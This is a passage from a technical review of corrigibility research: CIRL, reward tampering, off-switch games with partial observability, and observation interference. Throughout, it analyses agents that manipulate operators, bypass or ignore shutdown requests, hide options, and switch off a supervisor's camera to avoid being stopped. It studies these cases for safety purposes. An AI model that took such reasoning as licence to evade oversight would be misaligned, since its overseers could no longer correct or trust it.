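The utility function in the paper's figure doesn't quite produce these numbers. It gives manipulation a bonus of 1 whenever the agent keeps running, which exactly cancels the penalty for doing the wrong task, so the stated policy scores 4/3 if the agent is right and 0 if it is wrong. A smaller bonus gives results close to the reported ones. In the next table, the right task is worth 1, the wrong task −1 and stopping 0, and manipulation earns a bonus of 0.1 if the agent then does a task.

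| Agent | Model A is true | Model B is true |
|---|---|---|
| CIRL, confident in model A | 0.73 | −0.6 |
| CIRL, confident in model B | −0.6 | 0.73 |
| Leaves her alone and obeys | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With this bonus, a CIRL agent manipulates the operator only if it is more than 95% sure of one model. It then gains about 0.07 if it is right and loses about 1.27 if it is wrong. The bet is reasonable if the agent's confidence is justified, but the honest agent avoids this risk because it doesn't need a theory of how the operator responds to manipulation.

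With the losses Carey and Everitt report, the operator does not stay vigilant under both models, although they say she does. Suppose the agent is confident in model A, model B is true, and she wants the agent to stop. The manipulation makes her ask for task 2 instead of the shutdown she needs, and the agent does task 1. The example therefore involves both disobedience and a loss of vigilance, whereas the case of the chat-bot user who sees through the manipulation involves only disobedience.

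### Feedback that the agent can influence

CIRL's designers might reply that an agent which learns from a person should want her to be informative, so it has no reason to distort what she tells it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) found in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that this argument holds under three assumptions.

Their running example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function starts out rewarding rocks. If the agent walks past the user, she corrects its reward function. The agent can also change the reward function directly by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary reward-maximising agent uses these squares to make rocks and diamonds both count as +1, then collects both. An agent that judges the future by its current reward function, and foresees that a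 correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks.

Everitt and colleagues classify CIRL as *direct learning*. A direct learner has no reward function to tamper with, at least conceptually. It tries to maximise what the user really wants and treats whatever she provides as evidence of this. In the grid, a direct learner that knows her corrections are trustworthy goes to her as soon as possible, learns that she wants diamonds and collects them. If the grid also contained an untrustworthy source of information, the agent would not update on that information.

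To generalise this, they drew a causal diagram and traced the paths by which the user's data could affect the agent's reward. They assumed that:

- the data are private to the agent and don't directly affect the state of the world;
- the data carry no information about how the world works, only about what she wants;
- her rewards don't depend on the data.

Under these assumptions, the data can affect reward only through the agent's own later actions, so the agent can gain from influencing the data only by learning more from them. Their Claim 4 is that a direct learner's only possible instrumental goal for the data is to make them more informative about the intended reward function.

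That is an advantage over the ordinary agent, but it doesn't exclude the manipulating chat-bot. The bot's manipulation flips the user's request, and a flipped request is as informative as an honest one to a bot that knows about the flip, so the bot neither gains nor loses by manipulating her. In Example 26, the agent manipulates the operator to get the bonus, and the distorted report is a side effect that it expects to undo. Claim 4 concerns an agent's reasons to influence the data, so it doesn't cover distortion that happens for another reason.

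The assumptions can also fail in the cases that matter for shutdown. If a person's request directly cuts the power, it affects the state of the world, and the agent may have a reason to prevent the request. If she cares about being obeyed, like the user in the last row of the first table, her utility depends on what she asked for.

Everitt and colleagues point out several limits themselves. An agent might forcibly interrogate the user to get more informative data. Its conclusions are also highly sensitive to its prior and to its model of how the user's values produce the data. The agent's designer has to supply this model, because the agent never observes the intended rewards and so can't learn it from experience. CIRL's designers suggested modelling the user as noisily rational, but Everitt and colleagues note that this doesn't describe data the agent has tampered with. If the model is wrong,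 the agent may dismiss a correct update as uninformative.

They describe an alternative, the *counterfactual* agent, which doesn't need such a model to be specified. It works out which reward function the user would have given it if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, and then maximises that one. In the grid, the harmless policy is to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that she would then have rewarded it for collecting diamonds, so it collects diamonds whether or not it visits her. It has no reason to manipulate her actual feedback, because its goal depends on what she would have said without manipulation. For this to work, the agent must be able to learn how she gives feedback, and she must give it in the same way in the real and imagined cases. The agent may also ignore a real update that she wouldn't have made in the imagined case.

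All these results concern optimal agents in a causal model. They show when an agent has no reason to influence a person, but they don't show that it won't.

### Making control a constraint

Carey and Everitt found that older methods can fail in the opposite way from the manipulating chat-bot. In one of their examples, an agent built to be indifferent to shutdown is obedient but doesn't ensure vigilance. It obeys every request but first manipulates its operator, who may then not ask for a shutdown she needs.

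Their own proposal is to require both properties directly. The designer picks any utility function R for the agent's task, and the agent chooses the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P^{\pi}(C=0)=1,\quad P^{\pi}(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0))=1,\quad \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$$

The constraints are vigilance, obedience and caution, which together define shutdown instructability. If a policy that satisfies all three exists, the algorithm returns one (Proposition 19).

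Suppose the algorithm is applied to the chat-bot with R set to the time users spend talking, the goal that caused the original trouble. It rules out "never stop", which would score highest, and "manipulate and invert" because both are disobedient. It also rules out "manipulate and obey" because that policy destroys vigilance. Of the remaining policies, "respect and obey" gets the most talking time. The algorithm therefore selects the honest policy even with a bad goal, whereas CIRL rated the honest and manipulative policies equally even though it had the right goal.

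Vigilance and caution are both defined in terms of U, the human's true utility function, so designers would need U as well as an accurate model of the environment to apply the algorithm directly. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that if designers had U, they could simply build an agent that maximised it. Instructions would then be much less useful, though they would still help with non-obstruction, since the human might change her mind. Corrigibility was supposed to protect people from errors in the utility function, so Carey and Everitt accept that an algorithm which takes that function as an input isn't a satisfactory solution.

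The constrained bot may still be safer than a CIRL bot when U is wrong, because the obedience constraint doesn't depend on U. Suppose that 60% of users dislike the conversation, but the designers wrote U as if everybody likes it. Under that U, no user ever needs a shutdown, so every user counts as vigilant and the vigilance constraint no longer rules out manipulation. The bot then flips people's requests to raise the share who ask it to continue from 40% to 60%, and all the users it keeps talking to dislike the conversation. But it still stops for anyone who asks, while a CIRL bot with the same false belief would have no reason to stop for anyone.

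Carey and Everitt hope that designers can approximate vigilance and caution without knowing U. To support vigilance, AI advisers could debate a plan's merits in front of the human, or the agent could learn to explain the consequences of its plans. Interpretability tools, which examine a system's internal workings, might detect lying. For caution, they point to training methods that favour small or reversible effects. They expect existing methods to fall short in some cases, because Theorem 14 requires vigilance with probability one. No method that relies on a person's attention is likely to reach that standard, so some risk will probably remain. As a rough estimate for the chat-bot, if an obedient agent leaves its user unaware of a needed shutdown once in a hundred conversations, her expected loss per conversation is 1% of the harm the agent does when that happens. That loss may be tolerable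 for a chat-bot but not for a system that could cause a catastrophe.

### Later proposals

Nayebi's design in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* also separates control from the task, but it gives deference more weight than any task reward, whereas Carey and Everitt use constraints. Nayebi wants the agent to learn a small set of safety values so that no one has to specify all of human value. He bases this on his earlier result that when the set of objectives grows too large, alignment faces inherent complexity barriers, even for agents with unlimited computing power.

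He proves that the design is exactly corrigible in a single-round off-switch game in which the human and the agent see different things. Another theorem covers many rounds and agents that create other agents. It bounds the probability that the agent violates any of the safety criteria, assuming that the agent has learned each safety value with a mean-squared error of at most ε and that its plans fall short of the best possible by at most ε.

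This replaces Carey and Everitt's certainty with a limit on the risk, which is more realistic for a system that learns from data, but it still depends on a correct model. Nayebi acknowledges that the remaining problem is to learn the safety values accurately, and that the risk of reward hacking now depends on how well the data cover the relevant situations and how good the evaluations are. The average error can be small even when the error is large in rare situations, such as emergencies that call for a shutdown.

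*Corrigibility Transformation* modifies the training signal for an ordinary goal so that the system's score for each action depends on how well that action would have served the goal if the system had rejected any updates. Accepting an update or a shutdown therefore doesn't lower the system's score. In tests on navigation puzzles and on language models that write code, systems with the modified goal accepted shutdown and changes of goal, and still performed well when no updates took place. Most of the work on CIRL and shutdown lacks such evidence from trained language models. The tests measured something closest to what Carey and Everitt call obedience, so a system trained this way might still need a separate safeguard against misleading the person who decides whether to shut it down.

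## Whether behaviour can reveal what a person wants

A bot built to obey can do so without knowing what its user wants, but a CIRL agent has to find out. Condition 1 of Carey and Everitt's Proposition 18 requires the agent to be certain of the user's latent values by the time it decides whether to stop. Almost all its evidence about those values comes from her behaviour, including what she says and which buttons she presses.

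### The same behaviour from opposite values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns R into behaviour. The planner contains all her skills, biases and lapses. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

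They proved that any reward function fits any policy, because there is always some planner that turns one into the other. Suppose a woman sets her alarm for six every night, then switches it off when it rings and sleeps until eight. There are at least four explanations:

- She wants to get up at six but lacks the willpower when half asleep.
- She wants exactly what she does at each moment, which is to set the alarm at night and switch it off in the morning.
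- She wants the opposite of everything she does, and always picks the worst option.
- She wants nothing in particular and acts out of habit.

Watching her for longer wouldn't show which of the four explanations is right. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, and even then all four can fit her behaviour.

The perverse explanation uses a planner −p, which does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then −p(−R) = p(R), so a person who maximises R acts just like one who minimises −R. A user who asks a chat-bot to stop may want it to stop and be good at getting what she wants, or she may want it to continue and be perfectly bad at getting what she wants. A bot that gives these explanations equal probability learns nothing from her request. It also has no reason to prefer any course of action, because whatever it would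 gain under R it would lose under −R. It would stay uncertain but have no reason to defer to her, like the off-switch robot that treats the human as random noise.

### What a preference for simplicity can repair

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether that would work here. They measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

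Applying a planner to a reward function produces the policy, so an explanation that specifies both can't be much shorter than the policy itself. But some absurd explanations are hardly any longer. To express the explanation that the woman wants exactly what she does, a program needs only her policy, a reward of 1 for whatever the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, and a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This explanation is therefore among the simplest, as is the explanation that she wants nothing.

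Simplicity doesn't distinguish a reward function from its negative either. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only two minus signs, and so does turning it back, so the two pairs are about equally complex.

The sensible explanation, that she wants to get up but lacks willpower, probably needs a longer program than an absurd one. Under a typical simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability. If the sensible explanation needs 100 more bits, it starts out 2<sup>100</sup> times less likely, and observing more of her behaviour doesn't change that ratio because both explanations predict the same behaviour. The claim that the sensible explanation needs more bits is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out how much detail an account of human bias needs, how often people disagree about what is rational, and how long philosophers have searched for a simple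 account without success. The tie between R and −R doesn't depend on this conjecture.

Their results also require a "reasonable" programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right explanation is the single symbol 0, but they would have to know that explanation already.

They propose giving the learner *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about rewards or planners that nobody can deduce from behaviour. People must share some of these, because they often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational. Assuming that people tend to choose better options over worse ones is enough to rule out the perverse explanation.

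CIRL robots already make an assumption of this kind, since designers usually model the human as rational or noisily rational. Such a robot can therefore still learn from the human's behaviour, but the theorem shows that what it learns depends on an assumption that observation can't confirm. For example, a noisily rational person makes random mistakes, so if a robot assumes the woman is noisily rational and sees her switch off her alarm 300 mornings in a row, it will conclude that she prefers to sleep. If she wants to get up, each further morning like this makes the robot more confident in the wrong conclusion.

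### Small errors in the model of choice

Even with a correct model of how a person chooses, a learner may not be able to infer everything that person wants. If someone never makes mistakes and always picks coffee, her choices show that she likes coffee best, but not whether she would rather have tea or nothing. A robot that has run out of coffee then can't tell whether to make tea or stop. A noisily rational person reveals more, because how often she picks each option depends on its value to her. With unlimited data and the right model, a learner can recover how she ranks all policies, including stopping.

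*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines what happens when the model is slightly wrong. It measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite ways. At about 0.5, the two are nearly unrelated.

An error of any size in the noisiness parameter of the usual models does no damage by this measure. But if the learner is even slightly wrong about how much the person discounts later rewards, or about how her actions affect the world, no guarantee better than a distance of 0.5 is possible.

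Their explanation for the discount rate uses the example of a person who can go straight to a destination or take a two-step detour. The numbers in the next table are invented. A discount factor of 0.90 means that a reward one step later counts for 90% as much.

| Reward function | Direct route | Detour, first step | Detour, second step | Detour's value at 0.90 | Detour's value at 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
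| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 900 | −1,000 | 0 | 10 |

A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.90 expects the same behaviour under reward functions A and B, so no observation can favour one over the other. At 0.89, the direct route is still best under A, but the detour is best under B. The ambiguity is harmless while the agent faces the same choice and keeps using 0.90, but becomes harmful if someone later corrects the discount factor without relearning the rewards.

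The same thing happens when the world changes. In another of their examples, a person walks on a slippery grid, where a step to the right is equally likely to move her straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, while another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 on the slippery grid, so she behaves the same way under either. On firm ground, where a step to the right always goes straight, the first function rewards the step and the second penalises it.

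Skalse and Abate regard this as a serious challenge to learning people's real preferences. But they analysed the worst case, in which a single pair of reward functions that can be confused is enough to break the guarantee. Few people value the first step of a detour at 900 and the second at −1,000. Skalse and Abate suggest that a learner restricted to plausible reward functions might do better, provided the true one is among them. Favouring simple reward functions could help, though it can't distinguish a reward function from its negative.

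An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), mentions two ways to reduce these errors: adding detail to the model of choice by hand, and learning the model from data. Learning it from behaviour alone raises Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, unless the researchers already know what the people they observe are trying to do.

### Why a perfect human may still leave doubt

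Condition 1 can fail even if the model is exactly right and the human never errs. In a block-building game from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, one block already stands on another. The human will add one block and the robot another. She wants either a low shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block is worth 1 and each wrong one −1.

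If she wants the low shape, her only good move is to the side. If she wants the tall shape, she can start at the side or on top, and a human who ignores the robot picks either with equal probability. Suppose the robot starts out evenly split and sees her place a block at the side. By Bayes' rule, its belief in the low shape becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = \frac{2}{3}$$

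The paper calls this limit an *inference ceiling*. It comes from the overlap between the goals, so making the human more rational can't raise it. If the robot starts with a belief b that the human wants the low shape, the ceiling is 2b/(1 + b). When b is below 1/3, the ceiling is below 1/2, and the robot always builds the tall shape. Whether the human places her block on top or at the side, the robot puts its own in the other position, so she can't get the low shape even if she wants it.

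The chat-bot with polite users had the same problem, because silence fitted both kinds of user.

Repeated games can help the agent infer which shape a person wants. If someone who wants the tall shape picks at random each time, and the odds start even, then ten side moves in ten separate games with the same goal make the odds 1,024 to 1 that the person wants the low shape. But if the person always starts at the side out of habit, the extra games add no information. In an emergency, the agent may also have only one request to go on.

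### What teaching asks of people

A human who takes the robot's reasoning into account can remove the ceiling on the robot's belief. If she wants the tall shape, she should start on top, because nobody who wants the low shape would do that. A robot that expects her to reason this way can treat a side move as proof that she wants the low shape. If she is perfectly rational, its belief rises to 1, whatever it believed at the start.

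*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* calls such a human "pedagogic" and such a robot "pragmatic". It proves that they play as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start, in games where every goal has its own signal and the human can give that signal without making a worse move. In the block game, for example, starting on top is as good a move as starting at the side.

The next table shows how often the pair builds the right shape if she wants the low one 20% of the time and the robot knows this. A "literal" robot assumes that she ignores it.

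| Robot | Human who ignores the robot | Human who teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic | 60% | 100% |

The literal robot always builds the tall shape. The pragmatic robot does worse with a human who doesn't teach, because when she wants the tall shape, she starts at the side half the time, which makes the robot certain that she wants the low one. But it always leaves her a way to get what she wants, which the literal robot does not. The paper therefore argues that pragmatic robots give people more control even when the model of the human is inaccurate. This is a good reason to prefer a pragmatic robot if people can learn the signals, but if someone hasn't learned them, the robot may become certain that she wants the wrong shape.

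Teaching can also require unrealistic precision. If the robot starts out only 1% sure that the human wants the low shape, a human who wants the tall shape has little reason to avoid the side, because the robot will probably build the tall shape anyway. With a moderately noisy robot in the paper's model, starting on top gains her only about 0.017 points out of a possible 2. Even if she picked the worse of two options only once in 22,000 choices when they differed by a full point, she would start at the side about 46% of the time, because the gain is so small. A side move would therefore raise the robot's belief in the low shape only from 1% to about 2%. These figures are calculations, and the paper didn't test its method with people.

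### Assistance at scale

*AssistanceZero* provides some evidence from real people, using an assistance game in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The human sees a transparent blueprint of a house, which the assistant has to infer from what she builds. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each wrong one loses 1.

PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did poorly at this game. Most of the blocks an untrained assistant places are wrong, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. The best PPO version built only 7% of the house. It was rewarded only for blocks it placed itself, which the researchers warned could be dangerous because such an assistant might prevent the human from acting so that it could act instead. AssistanceZero, which built 27% of the house, uses a neural network to predict the finished house and the human's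 next moves, then plans ahead with those predictions.

The researchers also compared AssistanceZero with methods modelled on how language-model assistants are trained. One assistant learned to predict what human builders would do ("pretraining"). A second had the same pretraining and then learned to imitate an expert helper ("fine-tuning"). The table shows the results with a simulated human.

| Assistant | Blocks the human placed or broke | Share of the house the assistant built |
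|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | none |
| Pretraining | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then each built a house once alone and once with each of three assistants, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that after they removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero removed others like them. The researchers didn't compare it with a system trained on human feedback in the usual way, because that method was hard to apply to the game.

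The experiment also tested the usual assumption that people simply pursue the reward. Models built on this assumption predicted people's actions badly and built far too fast. One finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while people finished 25%. Assistants trained with such models performed worst. The best model combined planning with imitation of five people, and finished 26% in the same time.

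The researchers could learn this model because they had given the builders their goals. They knew the reward and had to infer only the planner, which avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Nobody can do the same for a person's real values, which aren't assigned and so aren't known in advance.

The result is encouraging for CIRL as a way to build useful assistants, but it provides little evidence about condition 1. AssistanceZero helps while it is still unsure which house to build, for instance by digging out a foundation once the human has outlined it. Players can only move, place or break blocks, or do nothing, so the human cannot order the assistant to shut down. Proposition 18 also concerns an agent that finds the best policy, whereas AssistanceZero approximates it. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* notes that computing the best joint strategy is intractable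 in general, even when players share a payoff.

### Knowing only whether to stop

An agent may not need to know everything a person values to shut down when it should. It might only need to know whether she would be better off if it stopped. Proposition 18 isn't stated in this form, but an argument like the shorter one given earlier proves this version for simple cases.

Suppose the agent can only go on or stop, and a decision to stop is as good for the human as a shutdown. Suppose also that the agent can always tell from its observations which option is better for her, given everything she observes, including her own values. An optimal agent then stops whenever stopping is better for her, so its policy is shutdown aligned, even if the agent knows very little else about her.

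The argument fails if the agent can continue in more than one way. Suppose an operator wants one of two tasks done. The right task is worth 3 to her, the wrong one −1, and stopping 0. The agent knows she wants a task but not which one, so it picks one at random, which has an expected value of 1. Half the time it does the wrong task, and she would have been better off if it had stopped. To be aligned, the agent would have to know enough to choose an option that is no worse than stopping under every possibility it can't rule out.

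Even the weaker condition needs a normative assumption, because replacing R with −R also swaps the cases in which she wants the agent to stop with those in which she wants it to go on. But her behaviour has to reveal much less, only which of the two she wants, and she can convey that with an off switch. If she presses it exactly when stopping is better for her, and the agent knows that she does, the agent can learn from each choice whether it should stop. She then has to be vigilant and make no needless requests, so the outcome depends on her ability to judge when the agent should stop rather than on the agent's ability to infer her values.

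## When the human and the agent know different things

A person can judge when an agent should stop only from what she can see, and the agent often sees things she can't. Condition 4 of Proposition 18 requires the agent to observe everything she observes apart from her values, whereas the off-switch game assumes she knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Andrew Garber and colleagues, including Stuart Russell, works out how deference changes when the person and the agent each know things the other doesn't.

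### An off switch with two partial views

In their game, chance picks a state S from a distribution both players know. The human and the agent each receive their own observation, which may reveal only part of S. The agent then acts, switches itself off or waits, as in the off-switch game. Both receive $u_a(S)$ if the action goes ahead and $u_o(S)$ if it doesn't. The original off-switch game is the special case in which the human observes S and the agent knows only the distribution.

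Garber and colleagues look for an *optimal policy pair*, a rule for each player such that no other pair has a higher expected payoff. Like the optimal joint plan in CIRL, this assumes that the players coordinate perfectly.

In the main example, a human wants to delete some files and knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The agent has code for the job and knows whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. The four combinations of operating system and code are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

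| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the human allows the code on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average, and refuses it on version 1.0, where it is worth −1 on average. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The human follows the same rule when the agent waits, and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This is the only optimal pair of policies.

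The human makes no mistake here. The agent bypasses her because her yes or no depends only on the version number, so her answer can't distinguish the +3 from the −5. Even if she ignored the agent's reasons for waiting, she would make the same choices in this game, and the agent's best response would be the same.

The agent's policy is shutdown aligned but not obedient by Carey and Everitt's definitions. It is shutdown aligned because the human, knowing only her version number, can expect 1.5 on version 1.0 and 2 on version 2.0, both better than the 0 she would get from a shutdown. It is not obedient because the agent runs legacy code whatever she would have said.

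### When waiting becomes optimal again

If the agent's observation adds nothing about the state to what the human's observation already reveals, there is an optimal pair in which the agent always waits. The human doesn't have to know the whole state, only everything relevant that the agent knows. Conversely, if the human's observation adds nothing to the agent's, there is an optimal pair in which the agent never waits.

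This is in tension with Proposition 18. An agent that meets conditions 1 and 4 already knows whatever the human observes, so it has nothing to learn by consulting her. The conditions that make a CIRL agent stop at the right times therefore remove its reason to wait for her decision. However, Carey and Everitt's agent may have learned some of what she knows from her request, whereas the agent in the off-switch game must decide, before she responds, whether to wait.

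A player who can report a complete observation can leave the decision to the other. If the agent can tell the human which code it has, she can allow exactly the two good combinations. The agent then always waits, and the pair earns (3 + 5)/4 = 2. If she tells the agent her version number instead, the pair also earns 2, but the agent never has to wait.

### More information without more deference

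Garber and colleagues proved that giving either player more information never lowers the payoff of an optimal pair. The same is true of giving either player more messages to send. However, the agent may defer less as the human learns more.

In a variant of the file example, the human's system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely.

| Her system | Type A | Type B |
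|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose she can see only the first digit of the version number. She refuses everything on version 1, because either type of code loses on average there, and allows everything on version 2. The agent always waits, and the pair earns 6/6 = 1. If she can see the whole number, the pair does best when the agent runs type A code without asking and waits with type B, which she refuses only on version 1.0. The pair then earns 8/6 ≈ 1.33. Her extra knowledge lets the pair avoid the −5 and accept every other outcome, but only if the agent stops asking about type A.

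Making the agent less informed can also backfire, by making it wait less often. In another example, an agent offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code, which helps novices but can harm experts. An agent that can distinguish few, some and many bugs waits unless there are many. If it can't tell some from many, it waits only when there are few.

In their example about messages, the agent can make three observations, two of which are rare and have probability p each. As printed, the example contains a tie because, with two messages available, the agent can do equally well by always waiting if it sends the same message for the common observation and one of the rare ones. Raising one payoff by half breaks the tie, and the next table uses this corrected version.

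| Change | Shared payoff | How often the agent waits |
|---|---|---|
| The human sees the whole version number | 1 → 1.33 | Always → half the time |
| The agent can't tell some bugs from many | 1.83 → 1.67 | Two times in three → one in three |
| The agent gets two possible messages instead of none | 7.5 → 9.875 | Always → with probability 2p |
| The agent gets a third message | 9.875 → 10.375 | With probability 2p → always |

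Since p can be arbitrarily small, adding a limited channel can make an agent that always defers almost never do so. If the channel can carry everything the agent knows, the agent defers again. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

### Who can see the danger

Condition 4 fails when the human knows something the agent doesn't, but it can hold when the agent knows things the human doesn't. These two cases affect shutdown differently, as an invented example shows. A robot moves crates, one in ten of which is unstable. Moving a stable crate is worth 1 to the robot's supervisor, moving an unstable one is worth −2, and stopping is worth 0. The robot's goal is to do what is best for her, and it has a correct model of how she makes requests.

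| Who can see that a crate is unstable | When she asks the robot to stop | What the optimal robot does | Expected utility | Shutdown aligned | Obeys her requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the supervisor | For unstable crates only | Stops when she asks | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| Only the supervisor | For every unstable crate and half the stable ones | Never stops | 0.7 | no | no |
| Only the robot | Half the time, at random | Stops for unstable crates only | 0.9 | yes | no |

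When only the supervisor can see the danger, the robot has to be able to infer it from her request to stop, as with the chat-bot user who could see a colleague. If she also asks the robot to stop for about half of the stable crates, then after a request the robot is still about 82% sure that the crate is stable, and moving it has an expected value of about 0.45. The robot therefore moves the crate even when she can see that it is about to fall.

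When only the robot can see the danger, it protects the human without her help, but it ignores nine in ten of her requests. Her requests violate condition 3 because most of them are needless, and she cannot tell which ones.

An agent that knows of a danger may still fail to prevent it. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that has detected a broken shelf bracket, which its operator can't see. Retrieving an item is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a fault, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let the robot continue. Asking her carries a penalty of 100. If she doesn't treat the question as evidence of a fault, she will say yes, so the robot continues without asking, and the stack comes down. By Carey and Everitt's definition, this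 robot is shutdown aligned, because nothing the operator can observe gives her a reason to stop it.

The harm disappears if both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a fault. She then knows to stop the robot when it asks. The robot sees only a 50% chance that she is the kind of operator who would mind the damage, but asking is still worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 on average. Over repeated rounds, she could also learn from the robot's questions or from falling stacks.

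Tong adds private information to *The Oversight Game* (2025), which extends the off-switch game to many states. In Tong's version, the robot can only go ahead or ask. If it could also stop by itself, it would have another way to prevent the accident when it was confident enough that the operator minded.

### Reasons to limit what the human sees

So far, the agent has not affected what the human can observe. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) asked whether an agent that shares her goal would ever restrict what she can observe. They define an action as interfering with her observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the reward but give her more information.

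Sometimes the agent does better by showing the human more. In one example, it installs CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips, on a machine that keeps no log. The installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without a log she shouldn't run it, and she gets 0. If the agent turns logging on, she runs the experiment only when it will work and gets 0.5 on average. The optimal agent therefore turns logging on, even though this reveals its failures.

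They also found three reasons for an agent to interfere. One is to pass on something that only the agent knows. Suppose the human asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and the agent knows which ones are compatible with her other software but cannot tell her directly. In every optimal pair of policies, the agent removes the incompatible versions from the list, and she can pick from what remains without knowing that anything is missing. If she knows the agent's rule, the shorter list gives her more information than the full one.

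Another reason is to find out what the human wants. For example, she may be choosing between two machines, neither of which is built for graphics work. The agent makes one look like a graphics machine, sees which she picks, and uses that choice as evidence of her preferences when it later has to choose for her. The agent has falsified a description, which most people would call lying.

The last reason an agent may withhold information is that the human makes mistakes. Suppose she has to choose between two settings, one worth 0 and the other worth either 1 or 7. A long manual gives the exact values, while a summary identifies only the better setting, so she treats that setting as worth 4. A noisily rational human makes more mistakes when the options are closer in value. With the noise level in the example, she gets about 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. The agent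 therefore shows her the summary, even though the agent has no private information.

Some optimal pair avoids interference if the agent has no private information, or if both players can tell each other everything they know. But these guarantees depend on the human playing her part optimally, so they don't cover her errors. Emmons and colleagues add that communication takes time and that people and machines may misunderstand each other.

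They also simulated a human choosing among five products, each with one quality that she could see and another that only the agent might see. The agent could communicate only by hiding products. When it had no private information, hiding anything lowered the payoff. The more it knew, the more products it had to hide to get the highest payoff, although hiding too many kept the human from using what she knew. If she chose almost at random, the agent did best by hiding four of the five, which made the choice for her.

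### Help that looks like misbehaviour

Emmons and colleagues point out that their agents interfere for the human's benefit. The researchers avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the agent's policy can still accurately judge how likely each state of the world is. But a human who doesn't know the policy can't tell whether the agent removed incompatible versions from her list or removed others to steer her choice.

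Interference also exposes a weakness in the definitions of shutdown. Suppose the supervisor watches the crates through a camera. She recognises unstable crates, but out of nervousness she also stops the robot from moving half the stable ones. If the robot has to obey her, she gets an average of 0.45 per crate. If it switches the camera off, and she then sees nothing to object to, it moves every crate and she gets an average of 0.7. The obedient robot therefore has a reason to switch the camera off, and she benefits on average when it does.

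The robot with the camera off is still shutdown instructable, because it would stop if she asked and stopping would leave her no worse off. She also counts as vigilant, because given what she can now observe, moving a crate is worth 0.7. Carey and Everitt wrote that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by withholding information, but this robot avoids it in just that way. Their definitions measure the agent's conduct against what the human observes, so an agent can satisfy them by letting her observe less.

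Garber and colleagues consider the objection that avoiding shutdown can't be bad if it maximises the human's payoff. They reply that the payoff in the model may leave out some of what she cares about. Even if it leaves out nothing, she may have no way to check that her agent matches the one in the model.

The robot that alone can see unstable crates ignores 90% of the supervisor's random requests, while a faulty robot that never stops ignores all of them. If she starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that her robot is faulty, twenty ignored requests in a row should raise her estimate to only about 8%. By then, a faulty robot would have moved about two unstable crates against her wishes, and she would learn more from the accidents than from the refusals. If the robot were supposed to obey every request, a single refusal would reveal the fault.

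That is a good reason to insist on obedience even from an agent that would serve her better without it, although here obedience halves her expected value per crate, from 0.9 to 0.45. If the agent could reliably explain what it sees, needless requests would be rarer and the loss would be smaller. But she can't rely on the explanations of an agent whose goal may be wrong, and the results on communication all assume a shared goal. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they are limiting what a user sees and let her override it. For the camera, that would mean a notice that it is off and a control to turn it back on, placed out of the robot's reach.

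## Whether the agent's decision brings about shutdown

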